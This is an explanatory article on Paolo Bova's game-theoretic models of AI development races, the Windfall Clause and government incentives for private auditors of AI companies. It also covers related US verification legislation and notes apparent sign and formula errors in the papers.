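# Paolo Bova's game-theoretic models of AI races and regulatory markets

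## Paolo Bova and the model of an AI race

Paolo Bova is a researcher at Teesside University in Middlesbrough, England, who builds mathematical models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to work out when it leads them to neglect safety and which policies would change that. Bova works mainly with The Anh Han and Alessandro Di Stefano, also at Teesside. Di Stefano lists Bova as a current doctoral student, and *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, March 2026), which all three co-wrote, still gives Teesside as Bova's affiliation. According to the Foresight Institute's profile, *Paolo Bova*, Bova took an economics degree at Cambridge in 2019, then joined Modeling Cooperation, a team of independent researchers who build models and software about competition for advanced AI. In a Future of Life Institute profile, also titled *Paolo Bova*, Bova gives the motive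 for the work: strong competitive pressure could leave only a narrow window in which to govern the technology.

Bova's best-known result concerns how governments should pay the private bodies that audit AI companies, and later joint papers deal with users' trust. Both lines of work grew out of earlier models of an AI race. Researchers turned to such models because they had little data. The effects of a new technology are hard to predict until people have widely adopted it, and by then it is hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A model can show what would follow from an assumed relation between risks and rewards, though it cannot supply the missing data.

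### The race and its payoffs

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) set out the race model on which Bova later built. Bova's papers cite the version published in 2020 and call the model DSAIR. In its simplest form, two firms compete to be the first to dominate some field with AI. Doing so safely takes W rounds of development. A firm that skips precautions works s times as fast (s > 1) and needs only W/s rounds, but with probability p_r it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. The first firm to finish takes a prize B, and firms that finish together share it.

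In each round, the firms share revenue b in proportion to their speed, and a safe firm pays a cost c for its precautions. An unsafe firm may be discovered in any round and lose that round's revenue. Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1, B at 10,000 and, for a short race, W at 100. The prize is then worth 100 per round of safe development, so the revenue and safety costs in each round hardly matter.

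Now suppose that each firm either always develops safely or never does. Payoffs are averages per round, in units of B/W, so a prize that arrives sooner counts for more. The chance of escaping disaster is p = 1 − p_r. Two safe firms split the prize and get 1/2 each. A safe firm facing an unsafe one loses the race and gets roughly 0. Its unsafe rival wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, which averages s per round, and keeps it with probability p, so its expected payoff is ps. Two unsafe firms each get half of that, ps/2. The figures in brackets below are for s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6.

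| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is safe** | 1/2 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
| **Firm is unsafe** | ps (0.60) | ps/2 (0.30) |

Leaving out revenue and safety costs changes the payoffs only slightly here. With the values above and no chance of discovery, the full payoffs are 51, 0.6, 61 and 30.8, compared with 50, 0, 60 and 30 in the simplified version.

### The dilemma zone

Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 is greater than ps/2, that is, when ps is less than 1. In terms of risk, safety is better for the pair when

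p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether firms will actually settle on safety is another matter. Imagine a large population of firms, half of them safe and half unsafe, that meet at random. A safe firm earns 1/2 in half its races and nothing in the rest, an average of 1/4. An unsafe firm averages half of ps + ps/2, or 3ps/4. Safety comes out ahead only if 3ps is less than 1, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

Game theorists call the strategy that does better in this comparison risk-dominant. In a large population, it is also more likely than the other to spread by imitation, however strongly firms respond to differences in payoff.

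For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, the model favours speed on both counts. Above 0.78, in their compliance zone, the danger is great enough that firms are careful without a regulator. The dilemma zone lies between the two thresholds, where firms would be better off if all were safe but competition leads them to be unsafe. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) and its journal version (Bova, 2024) print the two conditions with the signs reversed, as p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s). Han and colleagues' original statement and the algebra above both require p < 1/s and p < 1/(3s). The two papers' standard example, s = 1.5 with p_r = 0.6, does lie in the dilemma zone.

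As the speed advantage from cutting corners grows, the zone narrows and shifts towards very high risks, from 0.67–0.89 at s = 3 to 0.80–0.93 at s = 5. The region in which recklessness gives higher social welfare also grows. That result deserves some suspicion, because social welfare here means the firms' average payoff, which a quick prize raises. The basic model has no term for harm to anyone else. Han and colleagues found the same thresholds for a short race when the racers share the damage from a disaster, but that version still leaves out harm to the public.

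The model's parameters for speed and risk are also independent, though the two may be linked in reality. Bova and colleagues find that if faster development is itself more dangerous, far more of the plausible cases fall in the dilemma zone. They add that some researchers doubt this link, since safety work may be better targeted when the technology is close to being built.

Only part of the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off, though people often describe the whole zone that way. When ps lies between 1/2 and 1, being unsafe gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does. With s = 1.5, this covers risks from 0.33 to 0.67, including the standard example of 0.6. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the best reply to a safe rival is to be safe too, so neither of two safe firms gains by switching. Imitation still moves the population towards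 unsafe development, because a safe firm that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty or a reward to stay safe, but at these higher risks it might need only good grounds to believe that its rival is being careful.

Among other variations, Han and colleagues tested a conditional strategy that starts out safe and then copies the rival's previous move. It didn't change the thresholds in a short race, because the prize is mostly out of reach by the time the conditional firm reacts. They also found that adding firms to the race raises the upper threshold and makes the compliance zone disappear, because it becomes more likely that at least one firm is unsafe and wins.

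In a long race, the prize is so distant that revenue per round outweighs it. Safe strategies then tend to prevail, and the chance of discovery is the main constraint on an unsafe firm. A dilemma can still arise, but it is the opposite of the one in a short race, because firms are more cautious than their joint payoff warrants. By the model's measure, regulation to promote safety would make this dilemma worse. Bova's work on auditors assumes a short race, with B/W set at 100, so its conclusions depend on a prize large and near enough to far outweigh ordinary revenue.

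### Firms that imitate

None of this requires firms to solve the game. Han and Bova use evolutionary game theory, the study of games in which players copy strategies that earn more, instead of calculating the best move in advance. Every so often a firm compares its own payoff, f_A, with the payoff f_B of another firm picked at random. The probability that it adopts the other firm's strategy is given by the Fermi function:

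1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

Here β measures how strongly payoffs drive imitation. At β = 0 the firm copies the other with probability 0.5, and at very high values it nearly always copies a firm that earns more. Han and colleagues set β to 0.1. In the worked example, with the population evenly divided, unsafe firms earn 45 and safe firms 25, so a safe firm that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with probability 0.88. A firm can also copy a worse strategy by mistake, but this happens less often.

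Firms occasionally experiment with a strategy that nobody else is using. The standard simplification is that experiments are so rare that each new strategy either dies out or spreads to every firm before the next experiment begins. The outcome then depends on how likely a strategy is to spread from one firm to all the others. In a population of 100 firms with no preference for higher payoffs, the chance would be 1 in 100. In the example (counting only the prize), unsafe behaviour spreads from a single firm to every safe one about 65% of the time, while safe behaviour practically never spreads from a single firm to every unsafe one.

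The models' main output, calculated from these takeover chances, is the share of time that the population spends in each uniform state, such as everyone safe or everyone unsafe. Han and colleagues find that the population is mostly in the unsafe state at a risk of 0.6, and mostly safe or conditionally safe at 0.9. These figures describe a long run of imitation and experiment and do not forecast any particular year or company.

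Bova justifies this method by arguing that companies do not know what a new technology will be worth and auditors do not know how hard it will be to evaluate. Bova therefore expects both to experiment and to imitate whoever does well. Few companies can afford to work at the frontier, but those few have many possible applications to learn from. Bova concedes in a footnote that a handful of very large companies now lead the development of language models, and that such companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less inclined to learn by copying their peers. Bova still regards the method as a useful first approximation, partly because it is closely related to reinforcement learning and to simulations of many interacting agents.

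How much the concession matters depends on the level of risk. At 0.6, a firm that calculates makes the same choice as a firm that imitates, because unsafe development is the better choice against either kind of rival. Between 0.67 and 0.78, the assumption about learning affects the outcome, because two far-sighted firms with some trust in each other could settle on safety, while imitators mostly would not. An appendix to the journal version examines a related concern, the small number of firms. With about 10 AI companies instead of 50, behaviour becomes noisier, the companies divide their time more evenly among strategies, and paying auditors does less to reduce risk. The 10 companies still learn by imitation, however, so the appendix does not test the assumption about learning.

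### The Windfall Clause

In Bova's first race model, published two years before *Both eyes open*, firms calculate their choices. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), a technical report for Modeling Cooperation, starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Firms compete to build transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change most of society more or less irreversibly. Each firm has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that all goes well. If it doesn't, every firm gets nothing.

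Each firm in this model also has an "enmity", which is how bad it considers a rival's victory as a fraction of how bad it considers a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 means a rival's win is half as bad as a disaster. When all firms know one another's capabilities, the leader's best choice of safety is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 0.6.

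The Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues in 2020, would have AI firms commit to donating a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack studied whether firms would ever have reason to make this pledge. The answer depends on how the pledge changes the gap between winning and losing. Suppose the two firms in the example each pledge half the prize and regard money going to the good causes as 20% as bad as disaster. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The firms have less to lose from coming second, so they can be more cautious, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.47, even though the winner gives away half the prize.

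If firms pledge the whole prize, none gains by beating another, so all choose full safety. Each then gets the full value of the prize minus its dislike of the donation. Signing is worthwhile for a firm if this exceeds what it would expect from racing.

This is also why danger makes firms more willing to sign. Take two firms with an enmity of 0.5, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Before they know who leads, each can expect a payoff of 0.58 from the race. A total pledge therefore benefits them as long as they consider the donation less than about 0.42 times as bad as a disaster. With five such firms, the risk of disaster rises from 23% to 45%, the expected payoff drops to 0.33, and the limit rises to 0.67. The firms would then sign even if they liked the good causes less than a rival's victory. Greater enmity and more closely matched capabilities also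 raise the limit. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, because if the clause then failed or proved too weak, everyone would be worse off.

A firm might still hold off on signing in the hope that the others will sign without it. Bova and colleagues address this with a familiar kind of contract that takes effect only once every competitor has joined.

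Once the firms learn each other's capabilities, their incentives are less clear-cut than the report's conclusion that they "have no incentive to leave" partway through. If the leader would otherwise fall short of full safety, a clause that benefits everyone exists whenever firms rate the donation at no more than half as bad as disaster. Among such clauses, the leader prefers the one with the smallest pledge that secures full safety. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2, that pledge is about 65%, which gives the leader 0.87.

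But a leader whose lead is larger than its enmity would be fully safe without any clause, so the pledge only makes it worse off. With the two firms just described, this happens in about 56% of cases. If such a leader walks away, the good causes lose their donation but safety is unaffected. The problem is a leader that would choose a safety level of 0.8 on its own. Under a total pledge, with the donation rated at 0.4, its payoff is 0.6. It would rather leave and get 0.8, which brings back a 20% risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues mention renegotiation as a possible improvement, and it would work here, because a pledge of 29% would keep the leader fully safe and give it a payoff of 0.88. An early clause that nobody can adjust looks much less secure. O'Keefe and colleagues also feared that a firm with enormous profits may be powerful enough to frustrate a court that tried to enforce the clause.

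### Is it a race?

Bova had doubts about the vocabulary from the start. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race may help to bring one about, so the Windfall Clause report mostly uses the word "competition". Han and colleagues accept that rhetoric about the race, and about how near the finish is, could strongly affect the outcome, and they acknowledge that their model omits it. Including it would require letting the firms' beliefs about W and B vary with what they hear, instead of fixing both numbers in advance.

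Bashir and colleagues, a group that includes Bova, have more recently objected that formal work on AI governance concentrates on developers and regulators and treats a user's trust as a single decision to adopt a product. The race model has no users at all, and the faster firm takes the larger share of the market. If customers could keep checking a product and abandon an unsafe one, cutting corners would earn a firm less in each round. That could matter a good deal in a long race. Bova's work on auditors assumes a short race, in which revenue is 4 per round and the prize is worth 100, so customers would shift the thresholds noticeably only if they could deny the unsafe winner the prize.

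## How to pay private auditors of AI companies

In the dilemma zone, competition pushes firms to be unsafe unless something, such as an inspector, changes their payoffs. Governments could inspect AI companies themselves, but they usually know less about the technology and react more slowly. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that private bodies do most of the checking, under a government that decides what they must achieve. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the paper first came out in December 2019 and now works at Anthropic. Such a scheme would regulate both companies.

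*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes the scheme in more detail. The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods of meeting it. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but they can choose which and can switch. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency, because a regulator that misses the government's targets risks losing its licence. For the most advanced models, Hadfield and Clark imagine licensed companies testing whether a model can be made to help with biological weapons. A government expert group would judge whether the tests justify high confidence that the model is safe in this respect.

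All of this requires a government that can tell good regulators from bad ones. Clark and Hadfield themselves give two examples of what can go wrong when governments don't properly supervise private checks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely shielded from liability for their mistakes. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the checks it had delegated.

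In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues studied how a government can reward good auditors if it can't tell which ones they are. They called the private bodies "regulators" in the 2023 preprint and "auditors" in the 2024 journal version, where they applied the same model to private checkers in general.

### What an audit does to the race

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, and every company must have an auditor. The auditor moves first. It can pay for the staff and tools to evaluate the newest systems, which makes it a high-quality auditor, or save the money and be a low-quality one. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company with probability p_h, usually set at 0.6, while a low-quality auditor never does. The company sees which kind of auditor it has before choosing how to behave. It can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning safe only when its auditor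 is high-quality.

The firms therefore know something that the government does not. This is plausible because a company sees what its auditor asks for and which tests the auditor runs, while the government may see little more than a certificate.

A firm that is caught must slow down to half the speed of a safe firm, so its chance of winning against a safe rival is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. In the paper's formula, it also no longer risks a disaster. The table uses the same units and symbols as the one for the race without auditors, and the figures in brackets are again for s = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6.

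| With a high-quality auditor | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is safe** | 1/2 (0.50) | 0.6 × 2/3 (0.40) |
| **Firm is unsafe** | 0.4ps + 0.6 × 1/3 (0.44) | 0.32ps + 0.06 (0.25) |

Both versions of the paper omit the factor s from the unsafe firm's payoff against a safe rival. The table includes s because the thresholds that both versions give for a race without auditors require it.

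Whatever its rival does, a firm in this example does better by being unsafe when there is no auditor and by being safe when there is one. The biggest change is for a safe firm with an unsafe rival. The safe firm got nothing without the auditor, and now it has a reasonable chance of winning.

In an evenly divided population, safe firms do better than unsafe ones when 0.9 is greater than 0.72ps + 0.26, or when ps is below about 0.89. The limit rises to 0.97 if two unsafe firms get nothing when both are caught, as in a footnote to the paper. Without auditors, the limit was 0.33. Firms are jointly better off being safe when ps is below 1, and both new limits are close to 1, so good auditing removes most of the dilemma zone. For s = 1.5, firms would become careful at risks above roughly 0.35 to 0.41, instead of 0.78.

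### Bounties and vigilant incentives

High-quality auditing is expensive, so Bova and colleagues assume that a high-quality auditor loses 1 for each firm it audits, while a low-quality auditor breaks even. Without government help, auditors learn not to invest in quality. Paying all auditors the same amount doesn't change this, because high-quality auditors still earn 1 less per firm than low-quality ones.

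Under bounty incentives (renamed "Adversarial Incentives" in the journal version), the government pays an auditor an amount g for each unsafe firm it catches. Under vigilant incentives, the government pays g to every auditor and takes the money back from any that is found to have missed unsafe behaviour. With g = 1.2, the auditors earn the following.

| Firms are | Bounty: high quality | Bounty: low quality | Vigilant: high quality | Vigilant: low quality |
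|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Always unsafe** | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| **Conditionally safe** | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The result depends on the last row, where a conditionally safe firm acts safely in front of a high-quality auditor, so the auditor has nobody to catch. Under bounties, that auditor spends 1 and earns nothing. An auditor that is better at deterring firms can therefore collect less. Bounties would be even worse if low-quality auditors had a small chance of catching a firm, because only those auditors would meet an unsafe one.

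Vigilant incentives pay for the deterrent itself. The high-quality auditor keeps its 1.2 and ends up with 0.2. The low-quality auditor lets an unsafe firm through, loses the payment and is left with nothing. In general, write r_h and r_l for the two kinds of auditor's profits before any payment, and p_l for the low-quality auditor's detection rate. When firms are conditionally safe, high quality pays if

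r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²

which rearranges to

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²).

The probability of catching an unsafe firm is squared, presumably because an auditor must catch both firms in a race to keep its payment. With r_h = −1, r_l = 0 and p_l = 0, the payment must be more than 1, so 1.2 is enough. It would be too small if low-quality auditors caught more than about 41% of unsafe firms, because they would then keep the payment too often.

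The formula also assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If it finds out only a fraction q of the time, a low-quality auditor that catches nobody keeps g(1 − q) on average, and the payment has to exceed 1/q. If the government discovers half of the failures, it must pay more than 2. At a payment of 1.2, it has to discover more than 83% of them. Bova and colleagues say that vigilant incentives need a government that monitors AI incidents closely, and this simple extension of their model suggests how demanding that condition is. Waiting for harm to appear is easier than finding danger in advance, but it would be too late for the worst disasters.

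### Why auditors still lapse

Even with perfect monitoring, vigilant incentives don't keep every auditor at high quality. While all auditors are high-quality, conditionally safe firms and always-safe firms behave the same way and earn the same, so over time the firms can drift into being always safe. A low-quality auditor then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2, since there is no unsafe behaviour for either to miss. Auditors stop investing in quality, and a firm that then behaves unsafely isn't caught.

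Recovery is slow once firms always act unsafely. An auditor that improves its methods at that point sees its payoff fall from 0 to −0.57, because it still misses too many unsafe firms. Auditors therefore start to improve only after firms have drifted back to the conditional strategy.

A larger payment would speed up this recovery but lead to more intervention where the risks are low. In an appendix, Bova and colleagues report that at g = 2 auditors have reason to invest even when every firm is unsafe. But their printed payoffs imply that g would have to exceed 2.78, because an auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 keeps its payment with probability 0.36. The appendix would be right if that probability were 0.6, since g would then only have to exceed 1.67. The main argument doesn't depend on which threshold is correct, but the payment needed for a quick recovery does.

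### Would a larger bounty work?

The comparison at g = 1.2 puts bounties at a disadvantage, because a high-quality auditor paid by bounty loses 0.28 even in the best case, when every firm is unsafe. A bounty covers the cost of good auditing only if g is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Bova and colleagues expect readers to want bounties tested with as much money as vigilant incentives cost. They reply that more money would not reduce the risk, because bounties have no lasting effect on how firms behave, and they don't pursue the comparison further. Their reasoning is sound where firms are conditionally safe, because a high-quality auditor then never collects a bounty and so earns −1 however large the bounty is.

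However, the paper's payoffs allow for another outcome. If firms are always unsafe and the bounty is 3, a high-quality auditor earns 0.8, so auditors invest. Firms respond by becoming safe, so auditors no longer earn bounties and stop investing, and firms become unsafe again. This calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that large bounties could produce cycles instead of permanently poor auditing.

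The cycles would probably not bring much safety. In each cycle, the firms can become conditionally safe while the auditors are low-quality. The firms then act unsafely, and no auditor gains by improving. The firms leave this state only by drifting into being always unsafe, and when one of 50 firms switches to that strategy, it spreads to the rest only 1 time in 50. So the advice against bounties mostly holds, at least where firms can judge their auditor in advance. A firm that could not would sometimes mistake a good auditor for a bad one and act unsafely, and the auditor could then catch it.

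Bova and colleagues give other reasons to avoid bounties. An auditor paid for each violation it finds may exaggerate or invent violations, especially when real ones are scarce. Hostility between auditors and companies, where many safety advocates work, could also make it harder to agree on what the risks are. Bova and colleagues add that a ratings system can act as a hidden bounty if auditors who report more violations rank higher and so win more contracts.

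These arguments don't apply to bug bounties, the rewards that many technology companies, including OpenAI, offer to outsiders who report security flaws. The company funds the rewards itself, and the main burden of a valid report is the time it takes to fix the flaw. The company therefore has no reason to hide anything from skilled researchers, and skilled researchers earn more. Bova and colleagues think this would change if a regulator began punishing companies based on the reports. They also doubt that bug bounties could replace audits, since hunting for individual flaws may not reveal problems in a system's basic design.

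### Changing the assumptions

The journal article's appendix varies several assumptions. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 has no effect, though the same cut in the number of AI companies does. This result offers only limited reassurance about concentrated markets, because auditors in the model don't compete for clients and their number affects only how they learn. Bova and colleagues expect that a model with real competition would show fewer good auditors in a concentrated market.

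Bova and colleagues also tried mixing the two schemes. When 10% of the money is paid as bounties, vigilant incentives still work, though slightly less well. At 20%, good auditing collapses. They present this as a sign that bounties destabilise the system, but the cause may instead be the smaller vigilant payment. The total payment stays at 1.2, so a 20% bounty share leaves 0.96 for vigilant incentives, which is less than the extra cost of 1. A 10% share leaves 1.08, which is just enough. On these payoffs, a government that paid 1.2 in vigilant incentives and added a small bounty on top should avoid the collapse.

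Vigilant incentives fail if good auditing costs more than the payment. If high-quality and low-quality auditors are equally profitable, high quality becomes the norm, even where the risks are low. Bova and colleagues note that the difference in profit could be small for some uses of AI, or that companies might pay extra for a prestigious auditor. A government has to guess this difference before it sets the payment, and if it guesses too low, it would pay without getting better auditing.

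Fines for negligent auditors are the most powerful addition Bova and colleagues tested. A large enough fine after a disaster eliminates low-quality auditing except where the risk is very low. The fine could also be much smaller than one that would deter an AI company, because auditors don't stand to win the prize. But even a high-quality auditor misses four in ten unsafe firms in this model, and they warn that if careful auditors also faced heavy fines, nobody might want to be an auditor.

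### Who chooses the auditor?

The model matches each company with an auditor, whereas in a regulatory market the company chooses and pays its auditor. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators may win clients by helping them cheat, a form of regulatory capture. They propose that governments measure results and revoke regulators' licences. They also hope that competing regulators will report one another, and that supervising five or ten regulators will be easier than supervising a thousand companies. They accept that no design can make up for a government unwilling to regulate.

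Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they neither model capture nor solve it. They expect companies to pay more to auditors that are likely to judge them favourably, which is one reason they assume good auditing is less profitable. They write that if the prize for coming first is large, a company's rewards to a friendly auditor could outweigh anything the government offers. For example, with the model's usual prize of 100 per round, a firm that could race unsafely and undetected against a safe rival would earn 60 instead of 50. If payments to auditors are on the same scale, that gain of 10 is more than eight times the government's 1.2.

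They reply that a large company would find it hard to collude with most of a big and varied group of auditors, and harder still if the government were also watching. That helps if several auditors check each company, but much less if the company picks just one, because it then needs to find only one lenient auditor.

Indirect evidence from other industries points the same way. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear cybersecurity, though it does not measure how well they work. Drawing on earlier research, it describes auditors chosen by the audited firm as inclined to be lenient so that the firm will choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want to be chosen again, which gives them more reason to do good work. Public bodies also tend to be more involved where risks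 are severe and claims are hard to verify. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests and leave more routine audits to private firms.

### Independent verification organisations

In 2026, several American legislatures took up a form of regulatory market whose private auditors are called independent verification organisations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the approach to Hadfield and to the writer Dean Ball, whose version the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. There is no sign that Bova's work influenced these laws, but they have to deal with the same problem.

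Connecticut has gone furthest. According to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot programme, which an outside institute will evaluate. The auditing firm BABL AI notes that the pilot begins in July 2027. Fathom, which supported the law, explains that companies can volunteer their products for verification. Companies whose products pass get a seal of approval and evidence they can use in court if sued.

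The state decides who may act as a verifier, but AI Frontiers expects developers to choose and pay their own under this and similar schemes. Fathom's announcement describes the benefits for companies that pass and mentions no penalty for a verifier that passes an unsafe product. Vigilant incentives would need such a penalty, along with a payment that doesn't come from the client. The Connecticut scheme is also voluntary, which is an even bigger difference from Bova's model because a company that plans to cut corners can stay out. Careful companies may stay out too if they gain little by joining. CBIA, the state's business association, objects in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that the pilot offers no real protection from liability.

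SB 813, a failed California bill, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body. That would have drawn more companies in, but when the private body missed a danger, the people harmed could have borne more of the losses. Virginia has not set up a scheme so far. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only required a state commission to study the idea.

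The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, is closer to Clark and Hadfield's original proposal. According to AI Frontiers, it would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. No developer covered by the bill could opt out, and a government can revoke a licence, but developers would still hire their own verifiers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its aircraft are ready to fly. Boeing is an awkward example because Clark and Hadfield use the 737 MAX to show how delegated checks fail when the government neglects its part.

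AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they assess a company. An insurer keeps its premium in years without claims and loses money if it has misjudged a client, which is roughly how vigilant incentives treat an auditor. The government also wouldn't have to discover every missed failure, because people who had been harmed would make claims. Insurance works less well for disasters too large for the insurer to cover, because losses beyond what it can pay give it no further reason to be careful.

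## How much auditors need to detect, and how tests fall behind

In the examples so far, a high-quality auditor catches 60% of unsafe firms. This is roughly the rate that does the most good in the model of Bova and colleagues, not an estimate of what real auditors achieve. If auditors catch fewer unsafe firms, firms keep cutting corners where all of them would gain from being careful. If auditors catch more, firms slow down even where the gains from speed outweigh the risk by the model's measure of welfare, which Bova's papers call overregulation.

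### The best detection rate

Ideally, auditing would make firms safe exactly when that is better for them jointly, which is when ps is less than 1. Write h for the detection rate. With caught firms slowed to half the safe speed, as before, and two caught firms both getting nothing, safe firms do better than unsafe ones in an evenly divided population if

1/2 + h/3 > ps × [(1 − h) + (1 − h²)/2].

Setting ps to 1 and solving gives a detection rate of 0.61, or 0.65 if two caught firms can still win the prize at their reduced speed. The table shows, for each of two speed advantages, how high the risk of disaster must be before firms become careful.

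| Detection rate | Firms are safe if ps is below | Risk needed at s = 1.5 | Risk needed at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| **0.4** | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| **0.6** | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| **0.8** | 2.02 | any | 0.50 |
| **Best for the firms jointly** | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

At a detection rate of 0.8 and a speed advantage of 1.5, safe firms do better than firms that cut corners, even if cutting corners poses no danger, because detection is a strong enough deterrent by itself.

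The best detection rate also depends on what happens to a firm after an auditor catches it. The same calculation gives 0.45 if the firm has to leave the market and 0.73 if it only has to slow down to the speed of a safe firm. Harsh penalties can therefore make up for weak detection, which matters because Bova and colleagues expect real detection rates to be fairly low. But they think a complete ban is implausible in most cases, because it is hard to remove a powerful company from a market. Their example is Microsoft, which still operates in the markets where it got into legal trouble for anti-competitive behaviour. They would reserve shutdowns for truly reckless conduct. If detection turned out to be too good, they would rather soften the penalties than have auditors check less often.

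The government's payment to auditors has a similar trade-off. Welfare jumps once a vigilant payment exceeds the extra cost of good auditing. But if the payment is much larger, auditors maintain high quality even where they cannot deter firms, and they slow down companies whose risks are worth taking under the model's assumptions. A low payment avoids this but allows more unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone. To reduce that behaviour cheaply, Bova and colleagues suggest that auditors also enforce voluntary safety agreements between companies. Such agreements are more credible when somebody is likely to notice a breach, though companies have no reason to make them cover harm to outsiders.

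How bad overregulation looks depends partly on how the results are averaged. Bova and colleagues give equal weight to every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every risk from 0 to 1. By the thresholds of the basic race, about 60% of those combinations favour speed and 27% lie in the dilemma zone. In the remaining 13%, firms are careful without any auditor. An audit scheme could therefore do harm in far more of these combinations than it could do good, but nobody knows whether real AI projects are distributed similarly.

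### Language models and harm to outsiders

Bova and colleagues illustrate the problem with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They suppose that widespread use of these models to produce misinformation carries a risk of disaster of around 50%, and that development would have been about four times slower if companies had been unable to release a model until it stopped confidently making things up. They stress that these numbers are purely illustrative. With a speed advantage of 4, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 75% to 92%. Because 50% is well below that range, they conclude that auditing would mainly bring overregulation.

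The reason is that two safe firms get 0.5 each, while two unsafe ones get an average of 1, even with a 50% chance of disaster. An auditor that catches 60% of unsafe firms would not make these two act safely, but it would reduce their average payoff to 0.64. At the same 50% risk, however, a speed advantage of less than 2 would put the firms in the dilemma zone. Whether to audit language models therefore depends on whether skipping precautions makes a company more or less than twice as fast, which would be hard to find out.

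The value of auditing also depends on who bears the damage from a disaster. So far, a disaster has harmed only the firm that causes it. When Bova and colleagues add harm to the public equal to 20% of the social benefit of getting the technology as soon as possible, auditing looks considerably better. As they point out in the preprint, firms behave exactly as before because they don't bear this harm; only how their behaviour is judged changes. If the harm is large enough, overregulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and detection rates become easier to justify.

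If a disaster costs outsiders a fifth of the prize, the risk at which safety becomes preferable falls from 0.75 to about 0.63 for a speed advantage of 4. Speed is still preferable in the language-model example, but safety would be preferable if the harm to outsiders were more than half the prize. A fifth is a mild assumption, because a disaster on the scale that motivates much of this research could cost the public many times what the winning company stood to gain.

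Bova and colleagues also consider disasters that hurt every AI company, for instance by provoking a government backlash. They find that this shared harm makes firms easier to deter and, unlike in Han and colleagues' short race, enlarges the dilemma zone.

### Auditors compared with a government regulator

A government could also spend the money on its own inspectors. Bova and colleagues model this as a single regulator that catches 60% of unsafe firms and never lowers its standards. In the dilemma zone, this regulator deters all unsafe behaviour, while private auditors do not because they sometimes lapse.

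Outside the dilemma zone, the ranking reverses. In the language-model example, the government keeps catching firms that won't change, and their average payoff stays at 0.64. Private auditors give up, because a good auditor loses money when it can neither deter firms nor catch nearly all of them, and the average payoff returns to 1. Bova and colleagues call this a failsafe and conclude that auditors are the better choice for a government that is unsure how large the risks are.

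That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that the regulator cannot relax. A real agency could inspect less or soften its penalties if several years of experience suggested that the danger was small. The model lets private auditors, but not the government, respond to conditions. This is odd, because vigilant incentives already require a government that watches the industry closely enough to notice what auditors miss, and such a government would also learn something about the risks. It might learn too late, which the authors worry about with new technology in general, but then it would also be late in withdrawing payments from bad auditors.

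The assumption of equal detection rates is also doubtful, since the usual argument for private auditors is that governments have less expertise. It is harder to say which side the assumption helps, because a less capable regulator would miss more unsafe firms in the dilemma zone but would also interfere less where speed is better.

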